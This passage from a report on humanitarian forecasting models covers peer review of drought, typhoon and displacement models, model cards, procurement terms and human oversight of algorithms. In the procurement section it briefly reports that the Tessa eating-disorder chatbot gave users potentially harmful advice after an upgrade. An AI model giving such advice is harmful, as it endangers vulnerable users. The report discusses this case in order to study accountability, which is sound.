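| Host government | Faces questions about waste (worrisome) | Has to manage the crisis without early funds (bad) |

The cost-loss rule treats the cost of acting and the avoidable loss as if they fell on one party, but here the donor pays most of the cost and the families suffer most of the loss. The draft gives the example of a missed event that affected people would find unacceptable and a false alarm that a donor would find unacceptable. The matrix shows this conflict, which the cost-loss rule hides, but contains no rule for settling it.

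### Five steps and a model card

The Centre tried the draft on models from the Danish Refugee Council and from 510, the data team of the Netherlands Red Cross, and revised it in March 2020. The first version had concentrated too much on technical documentation, the Centre for Humanitarian Data explained, and risked overlooking issues that mattered to decision-makers. The Centre also wanted a simpler process so that more organisations would submit models. The revised process has five steps:

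1. The client completes a model card.
2. A technical reviewer completes a model evaluation matrix.
3. The client submits an implementation plan, which sets out what agencies will do with the output.
4. An ethical reviewer completes the ethical matrix.
5. The Centre writes a final report.

A model card is a short standard document stating what a model is for, how its developers built and tested it, and where not to use it. The Centre's version covers intended use, development, evaluation and operational readiness. The reviewer assesses the model under the same four headings in the model evaluation matrix, so readers can compare the client's description with an outsider's assessment.

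The implementation plan comes before the ethical review because reviewers cannot judge the harm of a false alarm without knowing what action it will trigger. For an exploratory model with no implementation plan, the review stops after the second step.

The revision also narrowed the expertise required of reviewers. The 2019 draft required a reviewer with expertise in the crisis concerned, but the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Call for Reviewers* asks only for technical and ethical experts. According to Poirier, in *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics*, reviews now cover operational readiness as well as technical rigour and ethics. A data scientist may assess operational readiness well, but is less likely than a local farming expert to notice that a model assumes the wrong type of maize.

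Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023) is the best outside account of how the process works. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes responsible AI, held four workshops with the Centre's team. Participants said it was hard to write a card that is complete but short enough for non-technical partners, who get lost in long documents. Reviewers used to academic papers can also find the card hard to read.

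### The Danish Refugee Council's Foresight model

Foresight predicts the total number of people forcibly displaced from a country one to three years ahead. The Danish Refugee Council (DRC) and IBM built it from 18 open data sources and applied it first to Afghanistan and Myanmar, and later to the Sahel. It combines machine learning with a Bayesian network, which represents how variables depend on one another as linked probabilities. Users can change one of the drivers of displacement and see how the forecast changes.

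The innovation team of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, carried out the technical review in the summer of 2020. The team had built its own displacement model for Somalia. It found that Foresight's developers understood and documented the model's scope, and that its forecasts could inform planning at the national level. But the model could not capture sudden or fast-changing displacement because of gaps in the data, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data.

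This limit matters because an agency most needs a warning when a new war starts. The Centre's summary gives no figure for the size of Foresight's errors. Even a low average error would not show that Foresight was useful unless it also beat a persistence forecast, which assumes no change, in the years when displacement jumped. Suppose three million people from a country are displaced, and the number rises to 3.2 million a year later. A persistence forecast would be only about 6% too low, yet it would miss all 200,000 additional people.

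The reviewers also credited Foresight with insight into the root causes of displacement. That is a stronger claim than saying it predicts well, and it requires different evidence. In Machefer and colleagues' study, food prices helped to predict crises but had no detectable effect on them. If the same is true of one of Foresight's drivers, a planner who changes its value on the screen will get a misleading answer.

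After the review, DRC and IBM worked on refining the model and looked for specific decision-makers who could use it. The Centre had carried out only the first two steps of the review, because nobody had yet defined what actions the forecasts would lead to. It promised an ethical review and a final report once those actions were defined, but neither seems to have appeared. A September 2025 copy of the Centre's file store, AmeriGEOSS's *Repository for PDF files*, lists Foresight's model card and evaluation matrix but no final report.

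### The drought trigger in Burkina Faso

The Centre for Humanitarian Data's own staff built the model behind the Burkina Faso trigger. The model uses a seasonal rainfall forecast from IRI, a climate institute at Columbia University, and the trigger releases money when the forecast gives a high enough chance of below-average rain over a large enough area. The review ran from May to December 2022, and the Centre's *Model Report* (2022) presents the findings.

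The technical reviewer, from the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre, considered the model simple, scalable and ready for a pilot, and found that OCHA had communicated its uncertainty clearly. The main weakness was the small number of hindcasts, which are forecasts for past seasons that can be compared with what happened. Because there were so few, the reviewer wanted more performance measures and a second source of forecasts to check against. The reviewer also recommended considering dry spells, since crops can fail mid-season even when the season's total rainfall is normal.

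The trigger required below-average rain over at least 10% of the area, and the reviewer asked how OCHA had chosen that figure. Readers need that explanation to judge how far to trust the figure. If the designers tried several percentages and kept the one that best matched a handful of past droughts, they may have overfitted. The match is better evidence if they fixed 10% in advance for some practical reason.

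The ethical reviewer, listed in the report as an expert from the UK's aid department, raised broader problems. The plan covered four regions but left out Est, which others had identified as high-risk on several measures, including food insecurity. Rainfall was the only trigger, although conflict and food prices also cause hunger in Burkina Faso. The plan would use $15 million while the country's main humanitarian appeal was severely underfunded, and nobody had fully analysed its risks and benefits. Affected communities and local organisations had little role in the design. The plan also gave no one a way to stop a payment, although an evaluation of OCHA's work in Ethiopia had recommended one.

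The ethical reviewer made 12 recommendations. Seven asked OCHA to explain, justify or discuss something, such as the absence of Est. OCHA could satisfy those by editing the plan, without changing who received aid. The other five required more than editing. They asked OCHA to carry out a risk-benefit analysis, examine whether a conflict assessment and a stop mechanism were feasible, and, in two separate recommendations, try to explain the model to local people and authorities.

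The Centre does not appear to have published an account of which recommendations OCHA followed. The review was also late, because the plan dated from 2021 and OCHA had already made the choices under review. The Honduran plan of 2026 allows a senior official to suspend a payment, so OCHA has at least accepted the idea of a stop mechanism, though the review may not have influenced this.

### The drought trigger in Niger

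Niger's trigger has two parts. One is a predictive model that uses seasonal rainfall forecasts, and the other uses the Standardized Precipitation Index, which measures how far past rainfall departs from normal. Either part can release CERF money, from six months before the July–September rainy season until one month into it. An academic from University College London carried out the technical review, and the whole process ran from May 2022 to January 2023.

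The most serious finding in the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Report* (2023) was that the forecasts correlated only weakly with observed rainfall in the Maradi and Niamey regions, and that the correlation in the north was low or even negative. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the year-to-year variation in rainfall that a forecast accounts for. At a correlation of 0.3, for example, that share would be only 9%. A negative correlation means that the forecasts tended to be wetter in the drier years, so a trigger based on them could be worse than none.

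The northern result may matter less than it appears, because northern Niger is mostly desert and few people farm there. The weak correlation in Maradi is more worrying because Maradi is a farming region. The reviewer recommended investigating the northern figures, tailoring the model to individual areas, and comparing its forecasts with the observational part of the trigger.

The reviewer also warned that the model could miss local rain shortages and that it leaves out irrigation and temperature, both of which affect harvests. But the observational trigger serves as a backup, like the one in Haiti's storm plan.

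The report is less clear about whether the model's level of detail is appropriate. The model produces results for squares with sides of 0.05 degrees, or about 5.5 km. One paragraph calls this appropriate for a national model, and the next calls it too fine for a model that depends mainly on rainfall. The second view is more convincing, because dividing a coarse forecast into small squares does not add information about any of them.

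The ethical reviewer considered a miss worse than a false alarm, since OCHA had chosen activities that would help people even in a normal season. That is reasonable, but false alarms still matter because they use up money that another country might need. The technical reviewer approved of the measures OCHA used to test the model, including its hit and miss rates, but the report does not give the rates. A donor reading it would learn that the forecasts were weak in some regions but couldn't work out whether acting on them was worth the cost.

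OCHA updated the model card in October 2022, partway through the review. As with Burkina Faso, there seems to be no public record of what OCHA changed in response to the final findings. Agencies took anticipatory action in Niger in 2022, before the review was finished.

### A typhoon that arrived during a review

The Philippines shows the risk of adopting a trigger before reviewing it. In September 2021, OCHA endorsed a plan under which CERF would release up to $7.5 million if a model from 510 predicted severe damage to at least 5,000 homes. The peer review began the same month. In December, Super Typhoon Rai damaged 1.9 million homes and killed hundreds of people, but the model's predictions never reached the trigger threshold. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Peer Review of 510's Typhoon Model and Its Use in the Philippines* reports that the storm strengthened rapidly less than 24 hours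 before landfall and that the forecasts did not predict the scale of the damage in time.

The same thing had happened with Typhoon Goni in 2020, which the ethical reviewer cites in recommending that the plan prepare for misses. The reviewer first completed the ethical matrix in November 2021, a month before Rai, but it was updated in July 2022, so it is unclear whether OCHA had the warning in time. Even with the warning, OCHA could not have improved the weather forecasts, but it might have arranged another way to release the money.

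510 was working on adding more sources of typhoon forecasts, and its lead developer credited the review with identifying key improvements. This is the best evidence that a review led to changes, though Typhoon Rai would have been reason enough to make them even without the review.

The Centre for Humanitarian Data's final *Model Report* (2022) on the typhoon model states in one place that the model "does perform well" when storms intensify rapidly or cause heavy damage, but elsewhere that it predicts very high damage poorly. The word "not" is evidently missing from the first statement, and a hurried reader could believe the opposite of what the reviewer found.

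### Eleven reports, none on hunger

The September 2025 copy of the file store lists 11 final review reports. Most of the dates below come from the Centre for Humanitarian Data's own publication lists:

| Model or trigger | Subject | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper/Smith mobility model | Population movement in Malawi | Undated |
| Cider | Poverty, estimated from phone data | March 2022 |
| 510 typhoon model | Damage to houses in the Philippines | August 2022 |
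| Burkina Faso trigger | Drought | February 2023 |
| Niger trigger | Drought | February 2023 |
| Bangladesh trigger | Flooding | July 2023 |
| INFORM Risk Index | Risk of crisis, by country | July 2023 |
| Nepal trigger | Flooding | July 2023 |
| Chad trigger | Drought | July 2023 |
| Global Displacement Monitoring | Displacement | July 2023 |
| ACLED's Conflict Alert System | Political violence | September 2024 |

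The count of eleven excludes Foresight, which was only partially reviewed. The Centre also published a model card for OCHA-Bucky, its own COVID-19 model, and in 2020 was seeking outside experts to review it.

None of the 11 forecasts hunger itself. The drought triggers predict rain, and the list does not include HungerMap LIVE, FEWS NET, the World Bank's model or the trigger that released $4 million for Honduras in March 2026. Outsiders know about that trigger's weaknesses from technical notes that the Centre wrote and published itself.

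It is unclear whether the process still runs. The call for reviewers was still online in July 2026, and an Access Now report from March 2026 mentions the framework as a current resource. However, there is little sign that anyone is using it. Five reports came out in July 2023, but the most recent review found, of ACLED's system, dates from September 2024.

### Who submits, who publishes and who reviews

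An organisation had good reason not to submit a model. Completing the card takes a long time, and the review might embarrass the organisation in front of its donors. Partnership on AI identified both worries in its workshops, as well as a fear that reviewers would label a model "unethical". If the Centre had insisted on publishing every finding, it would probably have received fewer models. Letting the client decide whether to publish was a way to get reviews done at all, and a private review can still improve a model.

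Because clients decide whether reviews are published, the published record is hard to interpret. Suppose reviewers examine 20 models and find serious faults in ten. Clients publish nine of the ten favourable reviews and three of the ten unfavourable ones. A reader would see 12 reviews, a quarter of them unfavourable, and think serious faults were half as common as they are. Poole had recommended an open archive of review results. In 2023 the Centre's moderators were still hoping that clients would agree to publish, so publication still seems to require the client's consent.

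The published reports include unfavorable findings. To its credit, OCHA disclosed the negative correlations in Niger and a long list of complaints about its own trigger in Burkina Faso.

Reviewers are still unpaid. The 2019 draft gives no reason, but it borrowed from academic journals, which rarely pay reviewers either. Unpaid reviewers can be critical without risking a fee. But they do the work in their spare time, and a moderator can't easily hold them to a deadline. The three trigger reviews took roughly seven, eight and ten months instead of one or two. Some reviewers were also unsure whether the Centre expected them to run the code, which is worrying because a technical review depends heavily on doing so.

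Journals can refuse to publish a paper until its writers fix it, but the Centre cannot require clients to make changes. Reviewers also depend on what the client tells them, and a client may leave unflattering facts off the card. These concerns are informed guesses rather than a count of actual problems. They came mostly from exercises in which participants imagined the feelings of clients and reviewers, and only three or four people answered the accompanying surveys.

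The Centre for Humanitarian Data has had a double role from the start. *The Centre's Predictive Analytics Focus* describes one team, set up in 2019, to build models and develop standards for checking them. Few other humanitarian offices had the skills for either job, so combining them made practical sense. The arrangement has not changed much since. In the Centre's *What is anticipatory action?*, OCHA's former head describes the Centre as validating models and then designing triggers.

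The reviewers come from outside the Centre, and the rules bar anyone with a conflict of interest, so their opinions count as independent. The rest of the process is weaker, because when the model is the Centre's own, its staff choose the reviewers, supply the documents and summarise the findings. Giving those tasks to a university in such cases would be a simple improvement.

### What a model card can't fix

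Documentation can make a gap in a model visible, and sometimes that is enough because someone else already has the missing information. If Malawi's drought insurer had circulated a one-page card in 2015 stating that the model assumed slow-maturing maize, an agricultural officer who knew what farmers were planting could have objected before the season began, without needing to understand the code.

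Often nobody has the information that a model card reports as missing. A card can state that Burkina Faso's trigger has few hindcasts, but it can't produce more past seasons. Foresight's card can state that the model won't catch sudden displacement, but an agency will still have no forecast of it. Closing gaps like these takes new data, a different model or years of prospective validation, all of which cost more than completing a card.

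Model cards also go out of date. When Partnership on AI surveyed the Centre's team midway through its project, the difficulty respondents chose most often was keeping documentation current. An accurate card for version 1.0 can be useless for understanding version 1.3. This is why the reviewer of the typhoon model wanted 510 to issue a numbered release for every version, with a list of the data behind it.

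A completed card may also make a model seem better than it is. Clients may see review as a stamp of approval, according to Partnership on AI, and a busy official may treat the existence of a report as proof that the model passed. Someone reading the Niger report would have to get as far as the correlations to correct that impression.

### Opacity and the people affected

Secrecy weakens accountability because a family that receives no early aid can object only if it knows that a forecast influenced the decision and roughly why. The family can't switch to another agency or vote the agency out, so a published explanation is one of the few checks it has. The Centre for Humanitarian Data (2019) accepted this when it set out to make models understandable to everyone with a stake in them, "including affected people". In Burkina Faso, the ethical reviewer found no information on how an outsider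 could learn how the trigger worked.

Publishing a technical report does not by itself meet that aim. The Burkina Faso and Niger reports are in English, which few farmers in either country read. One member of the Centre's team observed that documentation tends to be either too technical for anyone but machine-learning specialists or too general to be informative. The immediate readers of a model card will be other agencies, researchers, journalists and local officials, who can act on behalf of affected people without being accountable to them.

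Much of what people would want to know is not in the model. Someone living in Est would ask why the plan left out their region. OCHA's staff made that choice, so publishing the code would not explain it.

Disclosure is harder when agencies use outside software. *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026) reports that early users of algorithmic tools have struggled to discuss them meaningfully with local communities, often because the agencies themselves can't see how their suppliers' products work. The study was written for Access Now, a digital rights organisation, and is based partly on 70 interviews.

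### When secrecy is justified

Security is the most serious objection to disclosure. A forecast of where people will flee could help an armed group find them, or prompt a government to close a border. This risk justifies limiting the detail of a forecast, but not hiding the model's record of accuracy. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes a weekly public conflict forecast for provinces around the world, published with accuracy figures for earlier predictions.

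People might also manipulate a trigger if they know how it works, so the ethical matrix has a column for gaming. The risk depends on the input. Nobody in Niger can change a satellite's estimate of rainfall, but people could inflate the reports of suspected cholera cases used for the trigger in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Even there, secrecy is a poor defence because the officials best placed to alter the counts usually know the threshold, and spot checks would work better.

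Privacy matters much more for a model like Cider, which uses phone data, than for a rainfall trigger. The ethical reviewer in Niger noted that the trigger used no personal data. The owner of a model that does use personal data can keep the records private and still publish how often the model was right.

Companies may have a legitimate interest in protecting their code. Under the 2019 draft, clients can ask for confidentiality, so that reviewers see material the public does not. Outsiders can also test a model without seeing its code. Epic's first sepsis model was proprietary, but the Michigan researchers could show how poorly it worked because they had its scores and their own patients' records. Commercial secrecy is therefore a weak excuse for withholding dated forecasts. Cider's developers have made their code open and also encourage audits by independent organisations with experience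 in the field, because an internal audit can involve a conflict of interest, according to Global Policy Lab's *Recommendations*.

### Contracts, funding conditions and law

Peer review, documentation and disclosure depend on goodwill unless someone can require them. A purchase contract is the most obvious way to do so, because a supplier has to accept its terms to be paid.

Coppi argues that humanitarian procurement is badly suited to algorithmic tools. Agencies tend to compare prices for a fixed product, but software keeps changing after the sale. Many algorithmic tools also arrive as updates to products an agency already uses, so nobody makes a separate decision to buy them.

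Coppi gives the example of Tessa, a chatbot used by the US National Eating Disorders Association. Tessa originally gave only answers that people had written in advance. After its supplier upgraded it to generate its own, it began giving users potentially harmful advice. The supplier said the contract allowed the upgrade, but the association said it had never been told and would not have agreed. A supplier could change a forecasting model in the same way, and users would be less likely to notice because a wrong probability is hard to recognise.

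CDAC Network's *SAFE AI Framework*, from a group that works on communication with people in crises, lists contract terms that standard procurement does not yet ask for. Applied to a forecasting model, they would do the following:

- A right to audit would let the agency hand the supplier's past forecasts to an outsider for scoring.
- Notice of model changes would tell the agency when its earlier validation no longer applied.
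- Data ownership terms could ensure that the agency kept every forecast it received, with dates.
- Exit rights would let it leave if the model failed a test.

These terms have to be in the contract before an agency starts using the model, because the agency has little leverage afterwards. A small charity may have little leverage even beforehand. A right to audit achieves nothing unless the agency also budgets for an audit.

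A larger gap in procurement is that agencies don't buy many of the models discussed here, so there is no supplier to bind by contract. OCHA builds triggers itself, and it chose 510's typhoon model partly because it was free and open source. Coppi considers open-source systems that organisations develop themselves the least risky option, though most organisations can't afford to build them.

In 2023, Partnership on AI found no established standards for documenting or assessing humanitarian models, and the law does not currently fill this gap. Data protection law may bind a charity that handles phone records, but it does not cover poor rainfall forecasts. UN agencies also have legal immunities that make national rules hard to enforce against them.

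Canada's directive on automated decisions includes a binding peer review requirement for federal departments, and the official guide sets out a process that ends with publishing the review (Government of Canada, 2025). The directive covers even simple statistical models if officials use them to make or support an administrative decision about a client. It was written for the government's dealings with the people it serves, a very different setting from a UN drought trigger in Niger.

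The most practical way to require published reviews is probably through funders. OCHA manages both CERF and the review process, so it could require one for every trigger that releases CERF money, without waiting for a new law. CERF's considerations for new plans include whether a predictive trigger is feasible and whether the participants are committed to learning, but not outside review. Making every plan wait for a review would be a mistake while reviews take seven months or more, because a country could go through a whole drought in that time. CERF could instead approve a plan for one season and renew it only after a review has been published and OCHA has replied in writing to each recommendation. It would also have to start paying the reviewers.

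## Making human review capable of changing a decision

A published review can show how well a model usually performs, but someone still has to decide how to act on each new forecast. Agencies often promise that a person will check the forecast, but that check is useful only if it can change the decision.

Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has information besides the model's output, the time and skill to weigh it, and the authority to override the output, and when the agency records each override and the reason for it. Otherwise review is only sign-off, as when an officer receives a forecast an hour before the payment deadline and has no other data on the district.

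*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes a similar test. The overseer must be able to affect the outcome, know what is going wrong and what would help, be in control of their own actions, and want to prevent the harm. An official may not meet the last condition even with good evidence against a trigger and full authority to suspend it. If their main donor has praised the trigger, they may not want to be the person who suspends it.

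In Malawi in 2016, the working group had information and skill but no authority to change the result. Even reviewers with formal authority can lose it in practice. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers. According to a public register of algorithms, the caseworkers had the final say, but a staff member at a civil-society organisation pointed out that the register could not show their working conditions. The staff member suspected that caseworkers might be short of time and might have to justify any disagreement with the tool in writing to quality-assurance staff, which would make disagreeing more work than agreeing.

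*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking reviewers for a written reason whether they agree or disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements. The audit is needed because counting overrides doesn't show how carefully someone reviews. A reviewer who accepts 50 forecasts in a row may not be reading them, or the model may have been right 50 times. An agency could also plant a few forecasts with known faults and withdraw them before any money moved. Even five would be a useful test, because a reviewer who catches half of all faults would miss all five only about 3% of the time.

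### The case against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that rules requiring a human check can make matters worse. He examined 41 policy documents, including laws, proposals and official guidance. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines that word precisely.

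He first argues that people oversee algorithms badly, often rejecting good recommendations and accepting bad ones. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Part of the problem is that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

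He then argues that the promise of oversight makes a bad tool acceptable. Legislators approve a system they would otherwise have questioned, and when it fails, its operators are blamed. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An aid agency could make the same mistake by adopting an untested hunger model because analysts will check it, and then cutting the analysts' jobs.

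The best reply to the first step is evidence from real workplaces. In Allegheny County, as described earlier, child-welfare staff followed the risk score less often when it was wrong. Green acknowledges that study but thinks most of the evidence points the other way. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites another study of the county, in which workers' judgement narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation from 20% to 9%. But it also cites research on Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations in a way that widened racial disparities, and an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

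Lee and colleagues also ran their own field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They built two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave more than 70% of applicants different scores on a ten-point scale. For each application, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officer saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially.

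This is good evidence that experts don't always defer to a score. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. But the experiment did not test whether their decisions were right. When a score barely affects reviewers' decisions, they are protected from its errors but also gain little from it when it is accurate.

Another reply is that the irony of asking people to supervise a model arises only if the model forecasts better than they do. In hunger forecasting, FEWS NET's analysts did at least as well as the model in the direct comparison described earlier.

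Green would keep the human check, but he wants agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it in practice. Agencies would test this in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use the tool, and keep monitoring afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's written case.

He would also give algorithms more influence where they are trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. A well-tested rainfall trigger might qualify, but dividing scarce food between two warring districts requires too much discretion, however good the forecast. The approval stage is harder to transfer to aid, because a farmer in Niger has no vote in how the UN is run. But he is right that an agency that relies on reviewers to make a weak model safe should have evidence that they can.

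### Experiments with countermeasures

The best-known countermeasure is cognitive forcing, which interrupts automatic agreement. For example, a program may hide its recommendation until the user has committed to an answer. In a 2021 study, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared such measures with explanations. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing reduced automation bias more reliably in tasks made up of one-off decisions.

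Forcing measures don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with the help of AI recommendations. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias, particularly among participants who did not much enjoy effortful thinking. Such measures may therefore work least well for the people most inclined to accept an answer.

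Forcing can also reduce both over-reliance and accuracy. For example, an officer might correctly predict whether there will be a crisis in 70 out of 100 districts, while a model is right in 80 and the two disagree about 30. One of them must be right in each disagreement, so the model is right in 20 of the 30 and the officer in ten. If the officer sticks to her own answer in half of the disagreements, without knowing which half to pick, she will get 75 districts right on average, compared with 80 if she always defers to the model.

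A reviewer's overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right, which is likely only where she has information the model lacks.

Explanations of a model's output have a mixed record in reducing over-reliance. Across five studies with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog*, they reduced it only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. Green cites other experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. For a hunger forecast, "maize in this market costs 40% more than last month" is a useful explanation because a field officer can check it with a phone call. Nobody in the office can check a chart of 60 weighted inputs, though it may look more thorough.

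The reasons for showing reviewers a model's uncertainty are stronger than the evidence that it changes their behaviour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends giving reviewers a range instead of a single figure, but forecasters report that people tend to ignore the range. *Evaluating impact-based forecasting models for tropical cyclone anticipatory action* (2025) describes a more active approach, an interactive portal based on a 2019 typhoon. Users can see how the decision changes with the lead time, the threshold and the allowance for uncertainty.

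Accountability helps if it covers decisions to agree with the model as well as decisions to disagree. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people answerable for their decisions reduced automation bias. Making them answerable only for disagreeing would probably increase it. People also need a real choice. In the drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than overseers with a meaningful choice.

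*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a series of experiments in which paying people for accuracy made them more likely to override AI advice. The paper concludes that payment improved accuracy when people had advice, although one sentence in the results places the improvement in the condition without advice. Payment also made people more willing to withhold judgement, but still less willing than they were without the AI. An agency that wants its analysts to say when they don't know about a district should probably ask them before showing them the model's answer.

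Training is the most popular remedy, but it is weak by itself. Green cites evidence that training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but cannot eliminate it, and that the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the output. None of these experiments involved aid workers deciding on a hunger forecast, so an agency that adopts a countermeasure should test it on its own staff. Having reviewers record their own estimate before they see the model's forecast is the most promising option, because it takes little effort and the agency can score the estimates later.

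### Where food-security experts want AI

Anderson and colleagues' 2026 commentary in *Nature Food* gives the most direct advice on dividing this work between people and machines. Machefer and Vesco, who work on forecasting models themselves, helped write it, so it is not simply a defence of analysts' jobs.

The University of Maryland's *AI can help predict food crises* recommends expanding the use of AI where there are plenty of well-organised data, as in satellite monitoring and in climate and crop forecasting. It also suggests letting analysts search decades of FEWS NET reports in ordinary language to find past situations that resemble a new one. WorldPop's *Experts call for "human-in-the-loop" AI to safeguard global food security* adds that language models have saved hours of manual work by digitising agricultural reports. In each of these uses, a person can check the output before it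 affects anyone's food.

They advise against handing the final forecast of acute hunger to a model. Hunger depends on conflict, markets, weather and migration together, and many regions have too few past records for a model to learn how these combine. New threats may not resemble anything in those records. Armed groups and governments may also falsify data, and analysts can judge better than a model whether a source is credible. AI systems are improving quickly, so analysts may not keep that advantage for long, but the shortage of records of past crises will be slower to change.

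Their main example comes from East Africa in 2022. Some households had reached the most severe level of hunger, but the available representative surveys did not capture it. Analysts recognised the shortcomings of the Household Hunger Scale, a standard survey measure, and also looked at household debt, livestock sales and the animals' physical condition. Anderson told the University of Maryland that without this expertise, the crisis would have been detected much later.

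A single success chosen to illustrate an argument can't show how often analysts improve on the data. Expert judgement can also be wrong in one direction for years. For example, there is evidence that IPC analysts place too many areas just below the crisis threshold.

Anderson and colleagues therefore ask for more than a final human review. According to WorldPop, they want developers to number each version of a model and independent auditors to accredit it before it informs decisions. They also want systems to use aggregated or de-identified data. Under these proposals, a reviewer would know which version produced a forecast and whether anyone independent had tested it, which is much of what an ordinary sign-off lacks.

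### SituationHub's mistakes in Myanmar and the Palestinian territories

Mahanta and Johnson's *Beyond the algorithm* gives a rare account of reviewers correcting an AI system during humanitarian work. The system, GANNET SituationHub, is run by Data Friendly Space, which develops analysis tools for aid agencies. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes its answer from documents retrieved from a database. SituationHub summarises crises rather than forecasting them, but its summaries, like forecasts, inform decisions about where to send aid.

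After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the system took in government propaganda written and formatted like ordinary crisis reporting. The Myanmar Information Management Unit spotted it during a manual review, and Data Friendly Space's staff removed it from the analysis. In another case, the system cited a UNICEF document but took the information from a similar report on Cameroon, because of errors in loading and labelling the files.

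The account is not entirely clear about how far the propaganda got. One passage says staff excluded it from outputs that would inform decisions, while another says it had entered the output before anyone caught it. The people who noticed it were specialists in Myanmar from outside the company that ran the system. They had knowledge that did not come from the system's own sources, which is what a reviewer most needs.

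In the Occupied Palestinian Territories, the system repeatedly merged information on Gaza and the West Bank, which understated the emergency in Gaza and misrepresented the West Bank's different needs. Editing each report by hand would not have fixed the cause, so Data Friendly Space reconfigured the system to work by governorate, a smaller administrative area. Hunger forecasts carry the same risk, since a regional average can hide the one district that is starving.

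The system also repeated politically loaded terms from its media sources. Analysts corrected these before publication, and the technical team changed the system's instructions and sources. Data Friendly Space also avoids naming certain organisations, to protect staff and preserve access, and Mahanta and Johnson admit that this makes the reports less accurate. Human reviewers can therefore remove true information as well as false, and readers need to know when policy requires them to do so.

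Data Friendly Space now matches the amount of review to what is at stake. Background material gets a light check for obvious errors, while anything that informs spending or policy gets a closer one. Analysts fix isolated errors as they arise and pass recurring ones to the technical team. The system is sensible, but the only account cited here comes from the organisation that built it and doesn't report how many errors were found or estimate how many were missed. It shows that people can catch such mistakes, but not that they usually do.

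### Current advice to staff

In May 2026 the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, a training body, published a short guide, *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, with help from Data Friendly Space. The guide reports that three-quarters of humanitarian practitioners regularly use AI tools at work, but fewer than a quarter of organisations have a formal AI policy. Many staff must therefore be deciding for themselves how much to check the tools' output.

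The guide gives good advice on organising a review. Before using a tool, an agency should decide exactly where a person will check it and choose someone with the authority to act and the relevant knowledge, since a water engineer and a protection specialist will notice different faults. Overriding the output should be easy, and staff should record every override so that the agency can see where the tool performs badly. The agency should revisit these arrangements as the tool changes.

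The guide tells staff to check an output more closely when it is surprising or suspiciously neat, when the situation is changing fast, or when a major decision depends on it. Staff who checked only surprising results would miss errors of omission, because a forecast that a quiet district will stay quiet surprises nobody. Auditing a random sample of unsurprising forecasts would catch some of these errors.

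The value of a check depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how much harm the delay would do. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy tells staff that checking always takes less time than they would lose by acting on a flawed finding. This is often true, but a week of household interviews before a cyclone would do more harm than most false alarms, because the storm would arrive before the interviews were finished.

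The guide also calls for a named person to be accountable for every decision that AI informs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that this person must understand the system and be able to influence it. Without that understanding and influence, naming someone only determines in advance who will be blamed.

People affected by a decision also have a place in its review. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that oversight should let them understand and question the decision, and the guide recommends channels through which they can report errors. A family may know that its well is dry weeks before the fact appears in any dataset. Their report can change the decision only if it reaches a reviewer while the funding can still be changed.

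### Acting on confidence as well as probability

A reviewer's task is easier if the forecast shows how much the models' results differ. Forecasters often use an ensemble, a set of models or model runs with different starting conditions, settings or structures, because the evidence doesn't single out one as the best. Averaging the results can hide large differences between them. An average 20% chance of severe damage could mean that every model gives about 20%, or that half give almost 0% and half give about 40%.

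Bradley and colleagues tested a tool for cyclones that takes this disagreement into account. It builds on a decision method that Roussos, Bradley and Frigg published in 2021. In outline, the method works like this:

1. Start with the models that have the best support and note the range of probabilities they give. Then add less well-supported models in stages. Each larger set gives a wider range, and more confidence that the range includes the right answer.
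2. Decide how much confidence the decision requires, given what is at stake and how much uncertainty the decision-maker will tolerate.
3. Take the range at that level of confidence and apply a rule for acting on a range.

An invented example shows how this can change a decision. As before, acting early costs $1 million and avoids a loss of $4 million, so on a single probability the agency would act above 25%. A cautious agency might compare the cost of acting with the highest expected loss from waiting:

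| Models included | Probability of severe damage | Highest expected loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Best supported | 18–24% | $0.96 million |
| Best supported and plausible | 12–38% | $1.52 million |
| All | 5–55% | $2.2 million |

An agency satisfied with the best-supported models would wait, because $0.96 million is less than the cost of acting. An agency that wanted more confidence would use the second row and act earlier.

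An agency more worried about wasting money might instead act only if the whole range were above 25%, and then every extra model would make action less likely rather than more. Choosing a rule means judging which mistake is worse. Donors and families may disagree about that, so the agency should choose the rule openly before the season starts.

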